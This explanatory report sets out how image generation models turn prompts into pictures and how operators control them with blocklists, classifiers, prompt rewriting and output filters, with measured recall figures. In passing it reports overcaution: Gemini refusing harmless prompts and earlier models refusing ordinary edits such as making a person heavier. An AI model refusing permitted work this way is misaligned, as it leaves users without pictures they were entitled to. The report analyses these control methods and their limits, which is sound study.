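# Why image generation models are opaque, and why filtering their inputs and outputs gives only coarse control

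## How an image generator makes a picture

An image generation model is a neural network, or a chain of several, that produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many of the best-known ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. Companies that offer these models have to keep them from producing certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people. They do this mostly with checks outside the network, some of which refuse requests while others hide finished pictures. Understanding what happens between these checks helps in judging what they can control. This section uses a harmless prompt, "a doctor at a desk", as an example.

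### Text encoder and latent

A network called a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) that the image network can use. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. Encoders differ between models. According to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025), Stability AI's 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3 combines the language model T5-XXL with two versions of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, while FLUX.1 takes its word vectors from T5-XXL alone. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a complete vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4*.

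The image network usually works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for anyone to notice, yet a diffusion model working on pixels still uses a lot of computation to process it. They therefore trained two separate networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. In a typical version, a picture of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 × 32 × 4 (4,096 numbers).

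The encoder matters mainly in training. When a user types "a doctor at a desk", there is no picture to compress, so the program starts with a latent made of random numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve and unrelated to the prompt.

### Removing the noise

The network learns to turn such a latent into a picture by practising on real images that the developers have spoiled on purpose. Written for latents, the noising equation that Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, give is

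zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where z₀ is the latent of a real image, ε is random noise, and zₜ is the mixture at step t. The constant ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions: close to 1 the image is almost intact, and close to 0 almost nothing but noise remains. Suppose that one number in the latent is 2.0, that the noise drawn for it is −0.5, and that ᾱₜ is 0.64. The mixture is then 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the caption's vectors, and has to predict the noise. Training changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. A perfect prediction of −0.5 would give back the original, since (1.3 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 2.0.

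The network is trained to remove noise from a great many captioned pictures, and its weights come to encode whatever regularities help with that task. No one gives it a definition of a doctor. Some newer models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, use a variant called rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction between them. The rest of the procedure is much the same.

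Generation runs this process backwards. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent. The program uses this prediction to roughly estimate the clean latent, moves part of the way towards it, and passes the slightly cleaner result to the next step. Some sampling procedures also add a little fresh noise at each step, while in others the only randomness is in the starting latent. The number of steps has fallen. Rombach and colleagues cited 25 to 1,000 for the models of their day. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28, and Alibaba has cut Qwen-Image-2.0 from 40 to 4. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

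Left to itself, this loop tends to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, put into the form that most models now use. During training the developers sometimes blank out the caption, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

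prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Take one number in the latent, currently 1.3, with ᾱₜ again at 0.64. Let the network's noise prediction be 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with "a doctor at a desk". With w = 1 the combined prediction is simply 0.30, and the estimate of the clean value is (1.3 − 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.8 = 1.40. With w = 5 the prediction becomes 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70, and the estimate drops to 1.10. The program has taken the difference that the prompt makes and exaggerated it fivefold. (Ho and Salimans count w from a different origin, so that their 4 is the 5 used here.)

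Bayes' rule motivates the formula. If both predictions were exact, their difference would point towards latents for which the description is more probable, like a direction computed from an image classifier. Ho and Salimans note that a real network's predictions do not in general correspond to any classifier, so probability theory does not guarantee that guidance will work this way. Raising w brings pictures closer to the prompt but also makes them more alike. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off, and the survey *Generative Models* (2026) still lists it as a property of the method.

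### How words reach parts of the picture

The vectors for "doctor" and "desk" have to affect different areas of the image. In the design of Rombach and colleagues they do so through cross-attention:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the image supplies a query, a row of Q. Each token supplies a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. The program multiplies a position's query with every key to get a score, divides by √d (d is the length of the query) to keep the scores in a moderate range, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The position receives the weighted average of the values. For example, if we count only the two nouns, and a position low in the frame has scaled scores of 2 for "desk" and 0 for "doctor", the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the position receives mostly the value for "desk". Every attention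 layer repeats this calculation at every step.

Until about 2023, the network around these layers was usually a U-Net, which is built from convolutions. Convolutions combine each point with its neighbours, and the U-Net applies them first at ever coarser and then at ever finer resolution. *oboro* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as U-Net models. Peebles and Xie showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, could replace the U-Net. They cut the latent into small patches and fed these to the transformer as a sequence of tokens. With patches of 2 × 2, the 32 × 32 latent becomes 256 tokens. Their diffusion transformers produced better images when they used more computation, and the largest beat earlier diffusion models on a standard test with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These models generated images from class labels, not text.

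Stable Diffusion 3 extended the idea to prompts. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced its multimodal diffusion transformer and scaled it up to 8 billion parameters. The transformer puts word tokens and image tokens into one sequence, so attention runs in four directions: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text (*Seg4Diff*, 2025). In a cross-attention model, the text encoder's vector for "doctor" stays fixed while the picture takes shape, but in this joint design the image tokens also affect that vector, so it changes from block to block. Most leading models with a published design now work this way, according to *TIDE* (2026).

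### Autoregressive and undisclosed designs

Not all image generators use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) described the image generator in ChatGPT as an autoregressive model, unlike its predecessor DALL·E 3, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model builds its output one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, then draws one. Each draw is random, and there are no denoising steps to inspect or adjust. OpenAI did not publish the details of its version.

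A model can also combine the two designs. In GLM-Image, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in January 2026, a 9-billion-parameter autoregressive module lays out the picture's content token by token, and a 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder then renders it (The Decoder, *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*).

Even the model family is unknown for OpenAI's more recent products. The company declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive model or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data in general terms and gives no architecture. By November 2026 OpenAI was selling a newer generation, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026). Researchers have learned most of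 what they know about the inside of image models from open diffusion models, and how much of it applies to these products is unknown.

### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt "A doctor at a desk" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or clothes, the lamp, the window, or the viewpoint, but all of these have to be settled in the finished picture. In an even simpler example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter, though nobody had requested that colour. Faster designs have the same problem. *Jeveration* (Wang, 2026) describes a model that predicts all parts of an image in a single pass, and it needs a shared random state so that the parts all belong to the same one of the many pictures that fit the prompt.

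The random start determines some of what the prompt leaves open, but not all of it. The same start gives different pictures in differently trained networks, and some details hardly vary whatever the start. OpenAI measured this variation by generating 20 pictures from each of a set of prompts that describe a person in little detail, such as "a doctor". 35% of the prompts produced more than one gender with DALL·E 3, and 46% did with GPT-4o image generation. The rest, more than half for each model, gave the same gender in all 20 pictures. If each picture's gender were chosen at random with equal odds, that would happen about once in 524,000 prompts. Across all the prompts about individuals, 86% of the people DALL·E 3 generated and 79% of those GPT-4o generated were male. With GPT-4o, race varied more often than gender, and 85% of prompts produced more than one racial category.

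These figures describe whole products, and DALL·E 3 received its requests through a chat model, so they do not isolate the image network. Other components may also add details that the prompt leaves out. Qwen-Image-2.0, for example, has a module that expands short prompts into rich descriptions before generation. Still, the most likely source of such a strong default is the training data, and OpenAI planned to reduce the default by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

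### Two kinds of black box, and where control can act

People call image models black boxes for two different reasons. The first is that outsiders lack access to the model itself. Qwen-Image-3.0 was available at release only through an invitation-only interface, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text* called it unlikely that Alibaba would publish the weights. Users of such a model can only send prompts and look at the pictures.

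In the second sense, a model is opaque when people can see its internals but cannot explain what they do. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input, but the recording does not show which of them make the doctor a man. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a second model solely to answer questions about such activations, and *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) states that the internal mechanisms of these systems "remain poorly understood". Publishing the weights removes only the first kind of opacity. A company that keeps its weights secret has full access to them but may understand them no better than outsiders understand an open model.

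The two kinds matter differently for control, because some controls need no view of the inside.

| Stage | What happens to the example | What can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the text encoder | The system receives the words "a doctor at a desk" | Input filter |
| Text encoder | The words become vectors | Weight changes, steering |
| Denoising steps | The random latent becomes the latent of a picture | Weight changes, steering (including guidance) |
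| Decoder | The latent becomes pixels | Weight changes, steering |
| After the decoder | The picture is complete, and the user has not seen it yet | Output filter |

An input filter checks the prompt, or an image the user uploads, before generation. An output filter checks the finished picture. OpenAI uses both kinds of filter for Images 2.5. Changing the weights alters the trained network permanently, for instance so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. Steering changes activations, guidance or weights to move the image towards a chosen property. Prakash and colleagues treat the text encoder, the denoising network, the latents and the decoder as places to intervene.

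This report uses "affirmative control" to mean reliably determining what the model makes, as opposed to refusing requests or hiding results. Suppose an operator wants women in half of its pictures of doctors. An input filter can refuse the request and an output filter can withhold a picture, but neither can make the model draw a woman. The operator could generate many pictures and keep the ones that fit. This kind of selection is fairly common. For example, the showcase pictures on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4o image generation carry labels such as "Best of ~16". But selection works only if the model already produces the wanted picture often enough. If a prompt gives a man 20 times out of 20, the operator may have to generate many more pictures to get a woman.

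## How input and output filters work, and what they cannot see

When someone asks ChatGPT for "a doctor at a desk", several checks run before and after the image model generates the picture. None of the checks OpenAI describes examines the model's activations. An input filter therefore has to predict from a description what the model will draw. An output filter has the picture, but often has little information about where it came from or what the user wants it for.

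### Checks on the words

The simplest input filter is a blocklist. The program searches the prompt for words and names on a list and refuses the request if it finds a match. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company based its lists on its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and what early users did. It kept one list for living artists and extended another for public figures. Blocklists are fast, and anyone who has the list can work out why the program refused a prompt. But they ignore meaning. With "blood" on the list, the program would refuse "a doctor taking a blood sample" and accept a gory prompt that contained no listed word.

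A text classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that the company offers free to other developers. It takes text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. Developers can use the scores to set their own limits. A service that refuses everything above 0.5 would accept a prompt with a violence score of 0.42, while one with a limit of 0.4 would refuse it. Seven of the 13 categories, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so the classifier can flag a prompt as hateful but not an image.

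A classifier learns from examples, so it can also learn false associations. If hateful sentences in the training data often name a particular group, the name alone may raise a sentence's score. OpenAI tried to correct this with artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", labelled hateful when the subject was a group of people and safe when it was something like "black blanket". Adding 69,000 such examples also made an earlier version of the classifier better at detecting hateful text in general.

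The newest text checks use a large language model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) lists "safety classifiers" at this stage, while the card for Images 2.5 (dated 8 September 2026) lists policy checks based on a language model. Such a model can take a written policy and the whole request as input and produce a decision. It can treat a blood sample differently from a stab wound, and the operator can change the rules by editing text. OpenAI doesn't publish the instructions its model receives. DALL·E 3 already had a simple version of this check, since ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model and refused to write some of them.

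These checks all run before the image is generated, and even a filter that interpreted every prompt correctly could not reliably predict what the image would show. OpenAI noticed this when it built an image classifier for DALL·E 3. To save work, it labelled each training image safe or unsafe according to whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. Some flagged prompts had produced harmless images, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse.

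An operator may also refuse harmless words because of the images the model tends to produce from them. In late 2022 the researcher Eryk Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw "men kissing men" but not "women kissing women". In *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* (2023), he inferred that the second request was more likely to produce a pornographic picture, because the training data contained so many sexual images of women. If he is right, the filter compensated for a fault in the image model by refusing innocent requests.

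### Checks on uploaded images

Most current products also edit pictures that users upload, so the operator has a second kind of input to check. In 2022 OpenAI rejected every upload to DALL·E 2 that contained a realistic face, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. This very broad rule prevented many deceptive edits, but it also kept people from editing their own portraits.

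For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes image classifiers that block certain uploads, and a separate analysis of the upload and prompt together. The joint analysis is necessary because a harmless image and harmless text can combine into a harmful request. For example, a user could upload a photo of a neighbour with the prompt "in a prison uniform, in handcuffs" to create a damaging fake. Filters that checked the photo and the text separately would let both through. The April card for Images 2.0 doesn't list this joint analysis, though the monitor it describes also checked both text and images.

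Images of child sexual abuse get separate checks. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company uses hash matching to compare uploads with a library of known images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the hashes used for this purpose change little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. A program can thus recognise a known image without storing it. Hash matching recognises only images already in the library, so it is of little use for checking newly generated pictures. For images that are not in the library, OpenAI runs a classifier made by Thorn, an organisation that develops child-protection technology. OpenAI's guide for other developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends the same combination.

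*Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to build such a classifier. Some developers train a network on confirmed abuse images, which most people may not legally possess. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and infer abuse from the two results. The methods miss different kinds of image, but a company that buys a classifier usually cannot find out which method was used, or how well the classifier performs for different ages and skin tones. François and colleagues call these classifiers black boxes, meaning the first kind of opacity, a lack of access. This may be starting to change, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for its own abuse-image classifier.

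### Taking names out of a prompt

An operator can also change a request instead of refusing it. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. It added detail to vague requests, replaced brands with generic objects and removed the names of public figures. One of OpenAI's test prompts described Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt. ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader" and kept the rest of the scene, and the user still got a picture.

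Removing a name from a prompt does not always keep that person out of the image. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom the prompt had not named. It responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a classifier to detect public figures in the finished images.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect using 50 well-known copyrighted characters from films, cartoons and video games. The researchers tested five image models and one video model, and did most of their analysis on Playground v2.5, an open diffusion model. For each character, they generated a picture and asked GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, whether the character was recognisable in it. GPT-4V's answers were 82.5% accurate. The main measure was how many of the 50 characters it recognised.

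A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure. So He and colleagues added a second measure, which used another model to estimate the probability that the picture still showed the general thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse.

Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and about 24 when prompted with descriptions of about 60 words that left the names out. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough. For example, a request for a plumber from a video game produced Nintendo's Mario. This is probably because such words often appear with the character's name in the captions of training images, so the network has learned to connect them with that character. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that used the names, but it still drew some of the characters when the request didn't name them.

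He and colleagues then imitated DALL·E 3's rewriting step with GPT-4 and passed the new prompts to Playground v2.5. These are averages over three runs:

| What the image model received | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with the user's general request (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| A rewritten prompt | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| A rewritten prompt, with guidance away from the character | 4.3 | 0.81 |

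Rewriting cut the number by about half. It did not cut it further because a rewritten prompt can omit a character's name but keep the details that identify the character. For "Mario", GPT-4 described an Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that failed also contained more of the words that appear with the character in captions than those that worked.

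The last row of the table shows results with a negative prompt, which uses guidance to push the picture away from a description. This worked much better than rewriting alone, but the system must first identify the character to avoid. He et al. assumed that another component would do this, and only sketched how one might work.

The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, so its numbers do not describe current products. But the problem it measured is not specific to those versions, because a rule about names controls only names, and the network has learned to produce the same picture from many other prompts.

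### Adding descriptions to a prompt

Rewriting a prompt can also add something to a picture, which makes it a blunt form of affirmative control. In 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". It said users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but it did not explain how the technique worked.

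New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, and the image model had rendered it as the text of the sign. An OpenAI spokesperson told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

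For "a doctor at a desk", adding "female" to half of the prompts is a sensible approach. It can correct the image model's strong default to male doctors if the model follows the word, and the operator doesn't need to know where in the network that default comes from.

But the added words can have side effects. OpenAI reported several of them for DALL·E 3, in which ChatGPT chose the additions:

- A prompt about tiny potato kings on their thrones came back with a Filipino man and a young white woman standing among the potatoes.
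- Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the man's appearance and also the blurred background behind him.
- In a prompt about two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian also made the violinist look Asian, though the prompt did not give her race. Describing him as African had no such effect on her.

The last two cases fit the way the network uses prompts. Every position in the image can take information from every word, so nothing confines an adjective to its noun. In the potato kings case, by contrast, ChatGPT applied a rule about people to a prompt that had no people in it. OpenAI found that revising the prompts again with a second language model raised its score for good rewriting from 64 to as much as 77, but it launched DALL·E 3 without this step because of the trade-off between speed, performance and user experience.

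Salvaggio calls rewriting prompts without users' knowledge "shadow prompting" and argues that people cannot correct a change they cannot see. Hidden rewriting also hinders outside research, because someone who asks for 100 doctors and counts the women is measuring the image model and the rewriting together and cannot separate them. This concern is less serious where the operator shows the new text. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, its cloud service rewrote all DALL·E 3 requests by default but returned the revised prompt to the developer along with the image.

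The best-known failure of this kind of control came from Google. In February 2024 the company launched image generation of people in its chatbot Gemini, and about three weeks later it paused the feature because some of the pictures were historically inaccurate. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. Second, the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts.

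It is not certain where in the system the rule was applied. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* described Gemini as a chatbot that rewrites user prompts to make them more diverse, and noted legitimate reasons to do so in a product for a global audience. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean changes to the instructions, to the weights or to both. Either way, the system applied one rule to prompts it did not suit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

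A more capable language model should make fewer mistakes like these, because it can take more of the request into account. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 works through a request before it generates anything, and OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into safe ones. But this mode still controls the image through words, and the image network may fill in the rest of the picture as before.

### Checks on the finished picture

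An output filter no longer has to guess what the model will draw. The safety checker that accompanied Stable Diffusion in 2022 is a good place to start, because its code is public and short. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, goes through it. After the decoder has produced the picture, the checker passes it to CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar subjects close together. The checker then compares this embedding with 17 fixed ones, each of which stands for a prohibited concept. It measures closeness by cosine similarity:

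similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, and the checker computes

score = similarity − threshold + adjustment

If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture. The adjustment is normally 0, and raising it makes the filter stricter. The filter also checks a separate set of "special care" concepts. A match with one of these raises the adjustment to 0.01 for the main comparison but does not by itself hide the picture. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept with a threshold of 0.200. Its score is −0.005, so the filter lets it through. If it also matches a special-care concept, its score rises to +0.005 and the user gets the black rectangle.

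The developers published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Researchers later reconstructed the words, which according to Boykis are all sexual terms. She became interested in the checker because it blacked out a harmless picture of dolphins that she was making for a blog post. From the code, she could learn at most which numbered concept the picture had come too close to. She could not find out what in the picture caused the match, because nobody can trace that through the neural network that produces the embedding. The checker is therefore a black box in the second sense, although anyone can download it.

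For DALL·E 3, OpenAI also started from CLIP, but it replaced the fixed concepts with a small network trained to compute a single score for sexual content. Much of the work went into the training images, whose labels OpenAI had taken from prompts. It corrected those labels with an image-rating service from Microsoft, and staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to find a good threshold.

Another problem was pictures that were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI took 100,000 harmless images and replaced a fifth of each with part of a prohibited one. A classifier trained on these alone might learn only to detect the pasted rectangle, so OpenAI made a second set in which the pasted part was harmless too. Trained this way, and checking three overlapping sections of each picture instead of only the centre, the classifier caught 78% of a small set of difficult images, up from 48%.

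OpenAI also used this classifier inside the diffusion process. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier during the denoising steps to push the image away from sexual content. A user with an innocent prompt could then get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. This use went beyond filtering and required access to the diffusion process.

Images 2.5 uses a much larger model for the final check. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and says it handles both text and images. The company trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It examines all text and images that go into the image generator, and then the finished picture. If it finds a violation, the system blocks the request or the picture. In principle, such a model can distinguish a wound in a first-aid guide from the same wound in a threat, which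 a comparison with fixed concepts cannot do.

| System | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with its safety checker (2022) | No check by the safety checker | CLIP embedding compared with 17 concepts |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT (2023) | Blocklists, text classifiers, refusals by ChatGPT, rewriting | Image classifiers, including one built on CLIP |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Safety classifiers, then a reasoning model for text and uploads | The same reasoning model |
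| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Language-model policy checks, joint analysis of upload and prompt, then a reasoning model | The same reasoning model |

OpenAI has since published a system card for Images 2.6 too. The general arrangement has changed little since 2023, but the components have become far more capable and harder to explain. A person can read a blocklist and at least recalculate the 17 comparisons, but a large reasoning model is as difficult to interpret as the systems it checks.

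### What the pixels leave out

Many rules about images depend on facts that the image does not show. A sexual picture of an adult may be acceptable to an operator if the person is invented or is a real person who consented, but a serious abuse if the person is real and did not consent. The pixels can be identical in all three cases. A filter that receives only the picture must then treat them all the same way, so it will get some of them wrong.

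For example, suppose 100 pictures look alike to the filter, and the operator's policy allows 80 of them and prohibits 20. If the filter passes them all, it misses 20 violations, and if it blocks them all, it hides 80 pictures that it should have shown. A larger classifier can't improve on this unless its input contains more information.

Filters can identify famous people relatively easily, because there are many photos to compare with, and OpenAI built a classifier for public figures for DALL·E 3. For a private person there is usually nothing to compare with, so a filter can't distinguish a realistic picture of somebody's neighbour from an invented face. If the user uploads a photo, the operator can tell that the result is based on a particular image, but not whether the person in it agreed.

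OpenAI's head of model behaviour discussed some of these cases in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay published the week the company launched GPT-4o image generation. OpenAI did not want to decide which public figures were important enough to protect, so it set up an opt-out list for people who did not want to appear in generated images. The list records who has objected, which a filter cannot determine from a picture. But it records only objections, so people who have never heard of it are treated as having agreed.

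Age is also hard to filter for. Faces give some evidence of it, but some adults look young, and an invented person has no real age. An operator therefore has to make rules about apparent age and decide whether it would rather mistake adults for minors or minors for adults. OpenAI chose the stricter protections for minors.

It is even harder for a filter to detect whether a picture is true. Testers of DALL·E 3 produced realistic pictures of events that had never happened, including political ones. A photo of a real demonstration and a generated picture of a fictitious one may show the same crowd with the same banners, and telling them apart requires knowing what happened that day. Instead of filtering for this, operators mark pictures as generated. OpenAI adds metadata about a picture's origin to images from Images 2.5, along with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These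 marks can help others establish that a picture is generated, but not whether it is misleading, since a generated illustration can depict a real event accurately.

The most common difficulty for filters may be judging the purpose of an image. The essay gives the example of swastikas, which appear in both propaganda and history lessons. OpenAI decided against a complete ban and said it was working on better ways to identify harmful uses. The essay also describes how broad rules went wrong. Without clear guidelines, an earlier model refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, as if these features were inherently offensive.

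Users often say in the prompt what a picture is for, which helps a reasoning model judge the request. But they can give a false reason, and the model can't check what happens to the picture afterwards. For biological risks, OpenAI also has automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse over time, and it suspends some accounts. This slower review uses evidence that no single prompt or picture contains, but by the time it finds misuse, the user may already have some of the pictures.

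### Why operators rely on filters

Despite these limits, filters have practical advantages, which is why nearly all the controls in this section sit outside the image model. The most important advantage for an opaque model is that a filter needs only the inputs and outputs. It works on a diffusion model, an autoregressive model, or a product whose design nobody outside the company knows. The operator can stop a violent picture from reaching a user without knowing how the network represents violence.

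Filters are also separate from the model, so developers can replace them without retraining it. OpenAI found its problem with public figures during an early trial of DALL·E 3 and addressed it before launch by extending the checks around the model. In a test with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures, 2.5% of the early version's pictures showed a public figure, compared with none after the new checks were added. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 came out less than five months apart, and in that time OpenAI changed its description of the first text check and added the joint analysis of uploads and prompts.

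Changing the model itself can have less predictable effects than filtering its outputs. When OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data of its earlier models, the models also became less likely to draw women at all, because the removed images showed women more often than men. For DALL·E 3, the company relaxed the broadest data filters and relied more on narrow ones. A filter on finished pictures can also be unfair to women, if it hides harmless pictures of them more often than those of men, but it doesn't change what the model tends to draw. If the filter is too strict, the operator can change its threshold the same day.

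The same image model can also serve users with different needs. A medical publisher may need pictures of wounds that a children's app should never show. If the model could not draw wounds, it would be no use to the publisher. The right limits depend on the service and its users, so it makes sense to set them in each service rather than in the model.

All of this assumes that the operator controls the computer that runs the filter. When OpenAI generates a picture, the output filter runs on the company's computers, so a blocked picture never reaches the user. With open weights, the person who downloads the model is also the operator, and the finished picture is on their computer before any check begins.

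CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists Stable Diffusion's safety checker as a separate model, derived from CLIP. The image model can produce pictures without it. Boykis describes two ways of using Stable Diffusion in 2022. The version in Hugging Face's software library ran the checker after each picture, while the version people could download and run on their own had no filter. The downloadable version's documentation listed prohibited uses, such as showing people sexual content without their consent, but nothing in the program enforced the list.

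A filter that comes with open weights can still protect people who want it, such as a school or a company that builds a product on the model, and it can spare ordinary users from pictures they did not ask for. But anyone running the model can turn the filter off. If developers want a restriction to apply to everyone who downloads the model, they have to build it into the weights, because every user has to run them.

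## How much the filters catch, and what they block by mistake

A filter can miss a prohibited picture or block a picture that the operator's policy allows. Recall measures the first error and the overblocking rate measures the second. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

The share of violations a filter catches and the share of acceptable images it blocks also depend on the policy. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E from drawing any public figure, but decided to allow adult public figures when it launched GPT-4o image generation in 2025. Blocking a picture of a prime minister at a desk was therefore correct in 2023 but a mistake under the 2025 policy.

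### What OpenAI measured for Images 2.0

In April 2026 OpenAI published a count of what each layer of checks caught in Images 2.0. The company wrote prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content, and had the model generate the pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it violated policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures its filters would have stopped, either by checking the request (the prompt layer) or the picture (the image layer).

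In instant mode, where the model does not reason before it draws, 685 of 3,112 pictures violated policy. The image layer caught 598 of them and the prompt layer caught 529. Many pictures set off both, so the two layers together caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27.

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers may underestimate how many violations get past both. The image layer missed 12.7% of the 685 violations and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20 pictures, but the actual number was 27. With counts this small, some of the difference may be luck, but we would also expect it if some violations are hard to recognise from either the words or the picture. The prompt layer still caught 60 pictures that the image layer missed.

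In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 pictures violated policy, and the filters missed 58 of them. Recall was only 87.5%, which looks like a serious decline until the results are put on the same scale:

| Per 1,000 pictures generated | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violated policy | 220.1 | 66.8 |
| Caught by the filters | 211.4 | 58.5 |
| Missed by the filters | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |

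OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, so the filters had far fewer violations to catch, and those that remained were probably harder to detect. If thinking mode had prevented only violations that the filters would have caught anyway, the same 8.7 misses would be left in a pool of 66.8, and recall would be 87.0%, almost exactly what OpenAI measured. So the filters could have been just as good in both modes. The prompt layer's results also fit this explanation. It detected 77.2% of the violations in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, perhaps because thinking mode had already made the openly worded requests safe.

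This also means that thinking mode hardly changed the share of prohibited pictures that would have reached a user (0.87% in one mode and 0.84% in the other). Thinking mode may still be the better design, because someone with a borderline request gets an acceptable picture instead of a refusal, and less depends on the filters working.

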